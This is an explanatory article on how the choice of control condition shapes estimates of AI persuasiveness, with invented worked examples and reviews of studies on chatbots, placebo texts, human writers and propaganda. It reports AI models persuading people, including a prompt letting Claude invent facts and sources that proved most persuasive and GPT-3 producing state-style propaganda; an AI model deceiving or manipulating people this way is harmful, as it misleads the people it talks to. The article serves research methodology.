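# Choice of control conditions in studies of AI persuasiveness

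## What does the comparison arm of a persuasion experiment measure?

Research on AI persuasion measures whether, and by how much, text or talk from an AI system changes what people believe, intend or do. Most of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. University political scientists run many of the studies, and so do AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They usually run survey experiments, which Diaz, Grady and Kuklinski (2020), in *Survey Experiments and the Quest for Valid Interpretation*, define as experiments that deliver their treatments through a survey. Participants, mostly paid and recruited online, state their view on a policy, read or discuss something, then state their view again.

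The result of a persuasion experiment is the outcome in the group exposed to the AI minus the outcome in the comparison arm, which is exposed to something else or to nothing. The same chatbot output can therefore look very persuasive against one comparison arm and ordinary against another.

### Random assignment and the average effect

The outcome is often agreement with a statement, such as "the city should charge drivers to enter the centre", on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 100 (full agreement). Suppose a participant gives 58 after ten minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot's effect on her is the difference between that rating and the one she would have given that same afternoon without it, but nobody can observe both. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Asking her beforehand doesn't fully solve it. If she gave 50 before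 the chat, the chat accounts for all 8 points only if her answer would otherwise have stayed at 50, and people may well change their answer when a survey repeats a question.

Experimenters therefore settle for averages. Write Y1 for the rating a person would give after the AI, and Y0 for the rating the same person would give after the comparison. The effect on that person is Y1 − Y0. With E[ ] standing for the average over everyone in the study, the average effect is

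E[Y1 − Y0] = E[Y1] − E[Y0]

The left side requires both ratings from each person. The right side requires only two separate averages, and different people can supply them.

The comparison also depends on who is in each group. If participants picked their own group, those who chose to discuss traffic policy with a chatbot might have favoured the charge from the start. *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) expresses the resulting gap between the groups as the sum of the true effect and the gap that would have appeared if both groups had received the comparison. Random assignment, in practice a coin toss by the survey software, makes the second part zero on average. Any single assignment can still leave the groups a little uneven, but the argument for randomisation doesn't require identical groups, as EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About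 Causal Inference*, a methods guide from a network of social scientists, points out. A randomised comparison can still hide opposing effects, because a treatment that moves half the participants up a point and the other half down a point has an average effect of zero.

These safeguards keep the subtraction valid, but the researcher still has to choose what to subtract. In Holland's words, "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause", and Y0 is the outcome under that other cause. Greenland and colleagues describe a design with several treatments, of which the researcher designates one as the reference, typically no treatment, a placebo or the standard treatment. The mathematics works equally well for any of them. EGAP's guide gives the example of the claim that Wall Street caused the recession, which doesn't specify whether the alternative is no Wall Street at all or a Wall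 Street that had acted differently in some particular way. Similarly, the question of how persuasive AI is has no answer until someone specifies the comparison.

### The comparison arms in use

A contrast is the difference in average outcome between two named arms. The table lists the comparison arms that researchers compare with an AI, and the question each contrast is meant to answer.

| Comparison arm | What its members do | Question behind the contrast |
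|---|---|---|
| No message | Answer the outcome questions straight away | Do people who meet the AI end up with different views from people who meet nothing? |
| Placebo text | Read a text on an unrelated topic | Does the argument matter, once everyone has read something? |
| Placebo conversation | Chat with an AI about an unrelated topic | Does the persuasive content matter, once everyone has talked to a chatbot? |
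| Non-directive conversation | Discuss the topic itself with an AI under instructions not to argue for a side | Does arguing for a side add anything to discussing the topic? |
| Human text | Read a persuasive text by a person | Does the AI write more persuasively than these writers? |
| Live human | Talk with a person who tries to persuade them | Does the AI persuade better in conversation than these people? |
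| Static AI message | Read a fixed persuasive text by an AI, with no chance to reply | Does conversation add anything to reading? |
| Generic AI output | Receive AI text or talk produced without information about them | Does personalised output, produced with such information, persuade more? |
| Existing material | See an advertisement, leaflet or web page already in circulation | Would the AI change more minds than what people get now? |

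Every arm from "human text" downwards also tries to persuade, which makes it an active comparator. Researchers use the placebos because taking part in a study can itself shift answers, through the reading, the effort or the novelty of a chatbot. Porter and Velez (2021) call these nonspecific effects in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, and found no consistent practice in how published survey experiments handle them.

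The no-message group in one of Porter and Velez's experiments saw the words "Please continue" and moved on to the questions. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) used off-topic paragraphs as placebo text, on topics such as coral reefs and lighthouses. The control group in *DeliberationBench* (2026) chatted with an AI about travel. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used existing material, a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a human advocate argued for a pro-immigration policy. The "Balanced" chatbot in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) held a non-directive conversation, neither opposing nor endorsing participants' views on economic growth and the environment.

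The estimated effect of AI persuasion can depend heavily on the control condition. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot with no instruction to persuade, but still free to supply facts and counterarguments, lowered belief in conspiracies by 11.62 points from the first rating to the second. An openly persuasive chatbot did no detectably better. The estimated effect is therefore near zero if the chatbot without the instruction is the control, but it would presumably be large if the control were a chat about travel.

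Authors tend to call whatever condition they subtract "the control", which hides their choice of comparison. Readers therefore need the methods section to interpret a result "relative to control". In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the control group flipped through information cards that the researchers had picked to favour one option, so it also received one-sided persuasion, in static form. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of disclosure, the control group talked to the persuasive chatbot but did not see the card and banner disclosing its aim. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, uses "human control condition" for human-made persuasion added as a benchmark.

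### One invented experiment, several true headlines

The numbers that follow are invented. Each of five arms has 1,000 participants, all of whom rate the statement about charging drivers afterwards.

| Arm (invented data) | Average agreement | Minus no message | Minus placebo conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | 0 | −1 |
| Placebo conversation | 51 | +1 | 0 |
| Human text | 56 | +6 | +5 |
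| Static AI message | 57 | +7 | +6 |
| AI conversation | 60 | +10 | +9 |

Each of these headlines is a correct report of the point estimates:

- Talking to an AI raises support for the charge by 10 points (60 − 50).
- An AI's arguments raise support by 9 points, compared with small talk from the same machine (60 − 51).
- AI beats human writers by 4 points (60 − 56).
- AI and human writers are almost level (57 − 56).
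- Most of what a chatbot achieves, a page of text achieves too (7 points out of 10).

The third and fourth appear to contradict each other. They don't, because the AI conversation differs from the human text in two respects, its author and its format. The static AI message lets one take the 4 points apart:

60 − 56 = (60 − 57) + (57 − 56) = 3 + 1

Moving from reading to conversation adds 3 points, and moving from a human author to an AI adds 1. Someone who compared only the AI conversation with the human text would see a 4-point difference and might credit all of it to the AI's skill with words. The split also depends on the order in which the features change. An experiment with a live human arm could go from human text to human conversation to AI conversation, and the 4 points might divide quite differently between those two steps. Real designs also bundle features. The main contrast in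 *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) is between a fixed message and an AI dialogue that adapts to each player's first choice, so format and personalisation change together.

### Units and uncertainty

A percentage point (pp) is one point on a 0–100 scale of agreement or intention, so the first headline reports an effect of 10 pp. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If the standard deviation in the invented experiment is 25, an effect of 10 pp is a d of 0.4. The same 10 pp would give a smaller d in a population whose answers varied more. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting ranges would contain the true value.

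Some authors also report effects as a change in the percentage of people who support a policy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compares one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income with a placebo conversation about autumn. The persuasive conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which is equivalent to about 12 points on a 0–100 scale. On one item, recast as a vote for or against a monthly payment of $1,500, it raised the share of participants on the chatbot's side by 21 percentage points against the same comparison arm. That 21 is not directly comparable with another team's result on a 0–100 scale, because it measures a change in the share of people on one side rather than a change in average score.

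Some of the five headlines are better supported than others. With 1,000 people per arm and a standard deviation of 25, every contrast in the invented experiment has a margin of error of about ±2.2 pp. The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point effect runs from 7.8 to 12.2, well above zero. The interval for the one-point edge of AI writers over human writers runs from −1.2 to 3.2, so we can't tell from these data who writes better. It would take around 4,800 people in each of the two arms for that interval to just exclude zero. Contrasts between active comparators are usually small, so a study large enough to show that AI persuades may be far too small to show that it persuades better than something else.

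### Why a ratio depends on the control and a difference does not

Let a be the average after the AI conversation, h the average after the human text, and c the average in whatever control the two share. The two effects are a − c and h − c. Subtract one from the other:

(a − c) − (h − c) = a − h

When two persuaders are measured against the same control, the difference between their effects doesn't depend on which control was used. In the invented data, the AI's lead over the human text is 10 − 6 = 4 points against no message and 9 − 5 = 4 points against the placebo conversation. A researcher who only wants to know which of two persuaders does better could therefore leave the control out. If the two effects are measured against different controls, the comparison also includes the gap between those controls. For example, subtracting the human text's 5 points against the placebo conversation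 from the AI's 10 points against no message gives a lead of 5 points instead of 4.

Ratios are more of a problem because the control mean, c, does not cancel. "Twice as persuasive" means that (a − c)/(h − c) equals 2, where a is the mean in the AI arm (60) and h is the mean in the human-text arm (56). Against no message (c = 50), the AI conversation is 10/6, or 1.67 times as persuasive as the human text. Against the placebo conversation (c = 51), it is 9/5, or 1.8 times as persuasive. A control that averaged 52 would make the ratio exactly 2, and one that averaged 54, as a non-directive conversation might, would make it 3. As c approaches 56, the ratio grows without limit, even though the answers in the AI and human arms stay the same.

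A percentage advantage is also a ratio, so it depends on the control group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that conversation with GPT-4o beat a static message by 2.94 pp and was "41% more persuasive". Together, these figures imply that the static message had an effect of about 7 pp relative to the control group. If that control group had averaged one point higher, the same 2.94 pp difference would have been an advantage of nearly 48%.

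The choice between reporting a ratio and reporting a difference matters more when the control group is small. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI, a professional fundraiser or, in the control group, a partner who avoided politics. Compared with the control, the AI raised giving by 21.3 pp of the bonus and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pp. The difference is 14.7 pp, and the ratio is the paper's headline figure of "more than 3x". But the control group had only 341 people, compared with more than 1,000 in each of the other arms, and the interval for the fundraisers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pp. If the control group had happened to give 3 pp more, the ratio would have been about 5, and if it had given 3 pp less, the ratio would have been about 2.5.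 In both cases the difference would still have been 14.7 pp, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pp.

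## What should a control group see when the question is whether AI persuades at all?

To test whether an AI persuades at all, a researcher needs a control group in which nobody argues for a side of the issue. That group can receive no message, a placebo text, a placebo conversation or a non-directive conversation. These controls can produce four different results for the same chatbot, because a persuasive chat affects a participant in several ways at once. It takes ten minutes and some effort, makes her think about the issue, gives her facts and considerations (many of which any chatbot discussing the subject would have given her), and pushes her towards one side.

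Suppose these four influences simply add up. The average answer after the persuasive chat is then

no-message average + taking part + reflection + information + advocacy

They may not simply add up in practice, since a fact may have more effect on someone who is already thinking hard. But adding them makes it easy to see what each control removes.

| Control | What the subtraction removes | What stays in the estimate |
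|---|---|---|
| No message | None of the four | Taking part, reflection, information, advocacy |
| Placebo text | Part of taking part (reading, some effort) | Using a chatbot, reflection, information, advocacy |
| Placebo conversation | Taking part | Reflection, information, advocacy |
| Non-directive conversation | Taking part, reflection, most of the information | Advocacy, and information that only the persuasive AI supplies |

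If the AI's output is a text instead of a chat, a placebo text of similar length removes the whole of "taking part".

### No message

A control group that sees nothing is still useful, because people's answers change from one asking to the next even without persuasion. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue for a proposition when the participant's first rating was 50 or lower, and against it when the rating was higher. They counted any movement in the AI's direction as persuasion. Suppose someone who usually feels about 45 happens to answer 35 the first time. Her second answer will probably be higher whatever the AI says. Because GPT-5 argued upwards for everyone who started low and downwards for everyone who started high, this drift back to normal looks like persuasion in both groups. A control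 group scored in the same way shows the same drift, so subtracting its change from the AI group's change removes the drift.

Without its control group, *DeliberationBench* would have reported that chatbots polarise people. Its 4,088 American participants rated policy proposals on a 0–10 scale before and after a chat. Among those who discussed the proposals with an AI, opinions became more spread out, with the standard deviation rising by 0.11 on questions about US politics and by 0.10 on questions about AI policy. This rise was statistically significant when measured from before to after the chat (p < 0.01), but not when compared with the control group (p = 0.07).

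Comparing an AI group with a no-message control can't show why their views differed. The reason matters a great deal to anyone who wants to credit the AI's arguments, but it may not matter to a campaign manager, whose alternative to a chatbot is often to do nothing and who gains as much from a voter charmed by the novelty as from one convinced by an argument. However, some of the extra attention participants give the AI comes from being paid to read to the end, which a campaign won't reproduce.

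### Placebo text

Porter and Velez took the idea of nonspecific effects from medicine, where a patient may feel better simply because a doctor gave her a pill. Drug trials deal with this by giving the control group a sugar pill, which leaves out the known active ingredient. A placebo text for a survey is harder to design because nobody knows exactly which features of a text affect the reader apart from its argument. These could be its length, difficulty or mood, or the mere fact of reading news, so researchers have to choose a placebo text without knowing exactly which features it should share with the persuasive one.

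That choice can affect the result. Suppose the persuasive text argues for charging drivers to enter the city, and the placebo describes a coral reef. Reading about a reef may put some people in mind of the environment and make them a little friendlier to the charge. The placebo group's average then contains the effect of reading something, which the researcher wants to subtract, plus a quirk of this particular text, which she doesn't:

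estimate = effect of the persuasive content − quirk of the placebo

Researchers who use a single placebo can't tell how much its quirks affect the results. Porter and Velez therefore propose that researchers who don't know the nonspecific effects precisely should average over many placebos. If the quirks push the results in all directions, their average effect will be close to zero.

They produced about 5,000 short placebo articles with GPT-2, an early language model trained on more than a million web pages, and gave each participant in the placebo group one at random. They used this method in two experiments with 2,975 participants. In one, the persuasive text argued that forgiving student loans would harm the economy and shift the burden to taxpayers. The other used two versions of a news story about a request by the Ku Klux Klan to hold a rally at Ohio State University. One version stressed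 free speech and quoted a law professor defending the Klan's right to speak. The other stressed public safety and quoted the same professor saying the university had no obligation to allow the rally. Participants then rated their support for loan forgiveness, or for allowing the rally, on a seven-point scale.

The supplement to Porter and Velez gives each effect twice, in standard deviations:

| Persuasive text | Effect against no message | Effect against placebo text |
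|---|---|---|
| Rally, free speech | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Rally, public safety | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Student loans | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Both rally effects shrink by 0.03 standard deviations, which is the gap between the placebo group, who read a random article, and the no-message group. That is less than one point on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. On student loans, the two groups' answers were nearly the same. The rally gap could easily be chance, but it was enough to make the effect of the public-safety text no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

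So a placebo text is an easy precaution for a study that expects an effect of 10 percentage points, and may change the conclusion of one that expects 2. I would not conclude more than that from the experiments, because they measured the nonspecific effect of reading one short article. Ten minutes with a chatbot could have a much larger nonspecific effect.

One weakness of the GPT-2 placebos was that participants found them less believable than the persuasive texts when asked afterwards whether their article was a genuine news story and whether a human or a computer wrote it. Most participants still had at least moderate confidence in the placebos, and Porter and Velez saw no sign that the difference affected whether people complied with the task.

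Crabtree and Marx, in *Improving Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, examined the assumption that the quirks of placebo texts cancel out. They had GPT-2 write 250 potential placebos from each of 4,335 opening phrases and measured how positive or negative each text was. The tone varied greatly with the race, gender, religion, sexual orientation, party or home state mentioned in the phrase. GPT-2 had picked up these biases from its training text and magnified them.

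Averaging can't remove a bias that many of the placebos share. If articles that mention one party tend to be gloomier than articles that mention the other, an experiment about that party will subtract any effect of the gloomier tone along with the effect of reading, however many articles it uses. Crabtree and Marx therefore advise caution with GPT-2 and provide a tool for reducing the bias. They measured the tone of the texts, not readers' reactions, so it is unclear how often the slant would change a placebo group's answers. Articles written by today's models can also be slanted, even though they are far more believable than GPT-2's.

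Most studies of AI-written messages have taken the simpler approach of choosing a neutral text by hand, as Bai, Voelkel and colleagues did in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025).

### Placebo conversation

A page about reefs is a poor match for an AI arm that holds a conversation. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) used a closer one. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, while the control group talked to the AI about a neutral topic. Among those who discussed the theory, belief in it fell by about 20% on average. Both groups talked to the AI, so that experience alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The study leaves open whether the AI had to argue or only had to supply facts, though *Just the Facts* suggests that AI can persuade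 without being told to.

*DeliberationBench* had a particular reason to give its control group a chatbot. Six of its twelve topics, with 34 of the 65 proposals, were about chatbots themselves, such as how human-like they should be or which sources they should cite. Ten minutes with any chatbot might change someone's mind about these questions, and with a no-message control, that change would have counted as an effect of discussing the proposals. So a quarter of the participants chatted about travel with the same six models that the other participants used. The AI was instructed to discuss only travel, because these participants had just answered a page of policy questions and might otherwise have raised them and received the treatment too.

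The study's main test compared opinion changes after the chats with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens discusses policies in small groups with balanced briefings. The two sets of changes were related when people had discussed the policies with an AI (p = 0.02 for US politics, p = 0.01 for AI policy), but there was no evidence of a relation when they had discussed travel (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). This is reasonable evidence that the subject of the chat mattered, but it is weaker than it looks. The travel group was only a third the size of the discussion group, so a relation of the same strength would have been harder to detect there. Also, a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't show that the groups differ significantly.

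The travel chat also differed from the policy chat in more than its subject. The instructions asked controls for a "short" conversation, while the policy discussions lasted ten minutes on average. Subtracting the control group's change may therefore not have removed all of the effect of taking part.

Moore and colleagues used a placebo that more closely resembled the persuasive conversations. Control participants discussed a debatable but unrelated claim, such as "Dogs are better than cats", and still rated the original proposition. Unlike small talk about holidays, this holds the format of a dispute constant. All three persuasive arms moved opinion more than this control did. But those arms held 162 of the 171 participants in the comparison, leaving about nine in the control. If changes of opinion have a standard deviation of, say, 15 points, an average over nine people has a standard error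 of 5 points. The comparison can therefore show that persuasion took place, but it gives only a very imprecise estimate of its size.

Even when the control group's activity closely matches the treatment, participants' expectations may differ. In *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (2013), cited in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Boot, Simons and colleagues argue that an active control group is not enough to rule out placebo effects. Such a group does something comparable to the treatment, whether or not it involves persuasion. A patient can't tell the sugar pill from the drug, but a participant in a psychology experiment knows what she is doing and has ideas about what it should change. Unless both groups expect the same change in the outcome, the difference between their results may come from their expectations.

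This objection is fairly strong for chatbot studies. People who discuss tax policy for ten minutes and then see the same tax questions again can guess that the researchers are looking for a change, while people who chat about Portugal have no reason to. *DeliberationBench* also gave the two groups different instructions. It invited the discussion group to treat the chat as "an opportunity to explore your own views on this topic" and asked the travel group only to talk about travel. Researchers could measure the problem by describing each chat to a separate sample and asking how much they would expect it to change their answers. If the expected changes match, the objection is much weaker. A chat about the same issue with an AI that takes no side would be a better match, although it has its own drawback.

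### Participants who quit

A placebo conversation also identifies who in the control group would have taken part, a use researchers developed for door-to-door canvassing long before anyone applied it to chatbots. Canvassers reach perhaps one in five of the voters on their list. Those who open the door differ from those who don't. They may be older, for example, or more interested in politics. Comparing them with the whole control group would mix up this difference with the effect of the visit, but without a placebo visit, researchers don't know which people in the control group would have answered.

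Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, explain how a placebo visit solves this. Canvassers also knock on the control group's doors, but talk about something unrelated. In the researchers' experiment on abortion attitudes, the unrelated topic was recycling. The analysis compares only the people in each group who open the door and identify themselves, which they do before learning what the visit is about.

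The gain in precision can be large. Let N be the number of people in the experiment, half of them in each group, A the share whom canvassers reach, and σ² the variance of the answers. Without a placebo, the researcher compares the two whole groups and divides the difference by A, which also magnifies the noise. The variance of the estimated effect on the people reached is then about

4σ² / (N × A²)

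With a placebo visit it is

4σ² / (N × A)

Broockman and colleagues give the example of canvassers who reach 20% of the people they try to visit and move those people by 5 points. The difference between the whole groups is then only 1 point, and detecting it reliably takes about 80,000 survey responses. By the second formula, a placebo design would be as precise with 16,000 people on the list and interviews with the 3,200 who opened the door.

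In an online experiment, the equivalent of a closed door is a participant who quits when the chat window appears. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each arm has 1,000 people and the chatbot has no effect. In the chat arm, 200 people quit when they see the window. They would have rated the driving charge at 40 on average, and the remaining 800 rate it at 52.5. The no-message arm has no chat window, so everyone answers and the average is 50. The chatbot therefore appears to have raised support by 2.5 points. If the control group had also seen a chat window, the same sort of people would have quit, both averages would have been 52.5, and the estimated effect would correctly have been zero.

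Broockman and colleagues list three conditions for this to work, taken from earlier work by the political scientist David Nickerson. The same kinds of people must accept the treatment and the placebo, the placebo must not itself affect the outcome, and the same kinds of people must drop out of the two groups. Chatbot studies can easily violate the third condition. Suppose 50 opponents of the charge, with an average rating of 30, get tired of arguing with the persuasive AI and close the tab, while nobody quits the placebo conversation about travel. The 750 people left in the persuasive arm now average 54, and the useless chatbot again appears to have an effect of 1.5 points.

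Researchers can detect this by surveying people before the chat. In the invented example, those who finished the persuasive chat would have averaged 54 beforehand, against 52.5 for those who finished the placebo chat, so the researcher would know that the groups weren't comparable. Researchers can also ask everyone the final question, including those who quit. The difference between the groups then measures the effect of offering people a chat, which is smaller than the effect of having one but doesn't depend on who stayed. Even when the placebo works perfectly, the estimate applies only to people who are willing to sit through a conversation with an AI, which in the example excludes a fifth of the sample.

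### An AI with no side to argue

A non-directive conversation can still change people's minds even though the AI takes no side, which is a weakness in a control condition. Otherwise it seems to be the best control, because participants discuss the same issue as the treatment group, for the same time and with the same chatbot, and have much the same expectations.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in Britain to rate feminism on a scale from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"). Most then discussed the issue aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. For one group, the researchers instructed the AI to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough, and for another, that it has gone too far. For the non-directive group, the instructions named the topic but gave the AI no position. Members of the control group recorded a short statement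 of their views instead of talking to an AI, so they too had to reflect on the issue and put their opinion into words.

Compared with that control, the non-directive conversation moved opinion by −0.37 points, towards "not far enough" (p = .011). This equals 3.7 points on a 0–100 scale, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 6.4, calculated from the original standard error of 0.14. The shift was larger among people who started on the other side.

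The two directive arms look quite different depending on whether one subtracts the control or the non-directive conversation:

| Conversation | Effect against recorded statement | Effect against non-directive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI maintains "not far enough" | −0.96 | −0.59 |
| AI has no position | −0.37 | 0 |
| AI maintains "too far" | +0.38 | +0.75 |

Frantzi and colleagues report the first column, in which the pro-feminist AI was about two and a half times as effective as the "too far" AI. The second column subtracts the effect of GPT-4o without instructions (−0.37) from each of their estimates, which removes the pro-feminist AI's lead. The "too far" instruction then has the larger effect, 0.75 against 0.59, but the gap is small relative to standard errors of 0.12 to 0.16. Both columns are correct, because GPT-4o tended to move people towards feminism without instructions, and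 an instruction in either direction shifted them by roughly two-thirds of a point from there.

The authors suggest that the asymmetry arises because the model argues more coherently for positions that agree with its built-in tendencies. Their transcripts fit this explanation. The "too far" AI hedged in 89% of conversations, often changed the subject, and addressed users' reasons for disagreeing only a quarter of the time. Yet the instruction to hold that position seems to have moved opinion as much as the opposite instruction did, so the model's default lean may account for most of the asymmetry even if the quality of the arguments played no part.

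Judging by the transcripts, the non-directive arm seems closer to a treatment than a control. The AI without a position brought in new facts, statistics or examples in 73% of its conversations, compared with 98% for the pro-feminist AI and 88% for the AI arguing the other side. Subtracting this arm removes any effect those facts had on people's opinions, and facts may be a large part of how an AI persuades. It leaves only the effect of telling the AI to take a side. A difference near zero could then mean either that neither chatbot changed anyone's mind or that both changed minds about equally, as in *Just the Facts*.

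A non-directive control isn't always the cautious choice. It shrinks the estimate when the AI's default lean agrees with the assigned side, as with "not far enough". It enlarges the estimate when the two conflict, as with the "too far" AI, whose estimated effect rose from 0.38 to 0.75. A researcher who doesn't know which way the model leans on a topic can't predict which will happen.

The lean may depend on the prompt. GPT-4o had no position to defend in this arm, which is different from being told to be balanced, and a chatbot strictly instructed to present both sides might have moved people less. It is also unclear how much of the −0.37 was due to information. The control group spoke briefly into a microphone, while the others had a conversation that lasted ten minutes on average, so the estimate still includes the effects of time and of talking to a machine. The authors acknowledge that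 people may want to give a respectable answer about feminism, and a long conversation about it could strengthen that wish. They found no link between flattery and opinion change, but the AI flattered nearly everyone, so there were few conversations without flattery to compare. The result also comes from only one topic and one model, which has since been retired.

*DeliberationBench* makes it less likely that this result was specific to feminism or GPT-4o. Its six chatbots weren't told to persuade either, only not to reveal which model they were, and they shifted opinions on US politics and AI policy relative to the travel chat. The shifts were modest compared with those in studies that tell the AI to persuade.

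The right use of a non-directive conversation therefore depends on whose behaviour is in question. Someone who worries about a campaign that instructs a chatbot to win votes can subtract it, because voters could have discussed the election with an ordinary chatbot anyway. For someone who worries about the ordinary chatbot, it is the treatment and needs a control of its own. An experiment that includes a placebo conversation as well can answer both, since the total effect splits into two parts:

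persuasive − placebo = (persuasive − non-directive) + (non-directive − placebo)

Neither study allows the full split. Frantzi and colleagues had persuasive and non-directive arms but no placebo conversation, and *DeliberationBench* had a placebo conversation but no AI instructed to persuade.

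## Is AI-written text more persuasive than human-written text?

An AI text that persuades readers more than a placebo text does may still be no more persuasive than a human-written text. To test this, researchers replace the placebo with a human-written text that argues for the same side. The writer may be a paid survey participant, a foreign propagandist or a political consultant. Researchers also decide how many human texts to collect, which to keep and whether to have them edited. AI text has been slightly less persuasive than real propaganda, about as persuasive as text by ordinary people, and more persuasive than text by professionals on some subjects. The choice of human texts explains a good part of this variation.

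### Ordinary people

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans, run in late 2022 using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The first was about a public smoking ban and the second about an assault weapons ban. In both, participants read an AI message, an AI message that another person had picked from a set of five, a message by a member of the public, or a placebo text, such as one on the history of skiing. The third experiment covered four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, and had no human-written messages. In all three, participants rated their support for the policy on a 0–100 scale before and after reading.

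For the smoking ban, people from an online research panel wrote 50 messages in response to the same request GPT-3 received, which asked for about 200 words. All of these writers were amateurs who already leaned towards the ban. They had a modest incentive to try hard, since whoever wrote the most persuasive message would win $100, an average of $2 per message.

| Experiment | AI text minus placebo text (pp) | Human text minus placebo text (pp) | AI text minus human text (pp, 95% interval) |
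|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.62 | 3.36 | 0.26 (−1.60 to 2.12) |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | −0.52 (−1.74 to 0.70) |
| Four other policies | 3.15 | no human texts | no human texts |

Every effect against the placebo text is clearly above zero, but neither difference between AI and human text is. Weighting the two experiments by their precision gives an effect of about 2.7 points for the human texts and puts the AI texts 0.3 points lower, with an interval from 1.3 points lower to 0.7 points higher. GPT-3's messages could therefore have been anywhere from half as persuasive as the amateurs' to a quarter more persuasive, a wider range than "similarly effective" suggests.

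The AI messages were also longer, averaging 237 words against 200 for the human messages. If length helps, this gave the AI a small advantage unrelated to how well it writes. Knowing who wrote the messages probably didn't matter, since about 94% of readers in the weapons experiment thought a human had written the AI messages, almost the same share as for the human ones. Readers rated the AI author as more logical, better informed and less angry, and the human authors as more distinctive and as telling more stories.

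### Paid writers competing for a bonus

Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness*, from April 2024, covered 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, with a claim for and a claim against each. Three participants wrote about 250 words in support of each claim, knowing that the most persuasive writer would receive a bonus. Five Claude models wrote arguments for the same claims. Other participants rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument for it.

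The human arguments had the highest average score. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, scored slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Older and smaller models did worse. As Anthropic acknowledges, its writers were not experts in persuasion. They were similar to the writers in Bai and colleagues, so the two near-ties are better read as one finding on two sets of topics than as an easier test followed by a harder one.

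The AI score was an average over four prompts, including one that asked for logical reasoning and one that allowed the model to invent facts and sources. The prompt that allowed invention was the most persuasive overall, so the average understates how persuasive the model could have been for someone willing to deceive.

Anthropic's control condition had Claude 2 argue against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, instead of using no message or a placebo text. Readers' views barely changed, which the company took as a sign that inattention, noise and a habit of agreeing were not producing its results. This check is weak because a person who knows that water freezes at 0°C has little reason to change their answer to please a researcher, while a person with no settled view on space ethics may well do so. The nonspecific effects could therefore be close to zero on the control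 claims and sizeable on the real ones. This casts doubt on the absolute size of the effects for both Claude and the human writers, but not on the comparison between them, since they share the control.

### Real propaganda

Writers recruited for a study may not try as hard as people with a cause. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) therefore used as their human-written text six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with the Iranian or Russian state. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. For each topic, Goldstein's team gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from the original article, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as style examples, and kept three outputs of suitable length.

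In December 2021, 8,221 Americans each read articles on two of six topics and rated the main claim on all six. Their ratings on the four topics they hadn't read about served as the no-message control.

| What respondents read | Share agreeing with the claim | Minus no article (pp) | Minus original propaganda (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | 0 | −23.0 |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | +23.0 | 0 |
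| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% | +19.1 | −3.9 |
| GPT-3, minus two articles that missed the point | 45.6% | +21.2 | −1.8 |
| GPT-3 with an edited prompt | 46.4% | +22.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-3 with an edited prompt, best of three | 52.7% | +28.3 | +5.3 |

The same AI model starts 3.9 points behind the propagandists and ends 5.3 points ahead, without anyone rewriting its articles. A person read the outputs and discarded two that never made the intended claim, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. Separately, the researchers edited the prompt by correcting the English in the example articles and replacing the excerpt from the original with a plain statement of its claim. The last row combines the edited prompt with a choice of the best article on each topic.

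The edited prompt contained the sentence that respondents would later rate, while the original propagandists wrote without knowing which sentence that would be. Goldstein and colleagues raise a version of this objection and point out that respondents found GPT-3's articles at least as trustworthy and well written as the originals. Those ratings show that the articles were competent, but GPT-3 still had the advantage of being given the sentence in advance.

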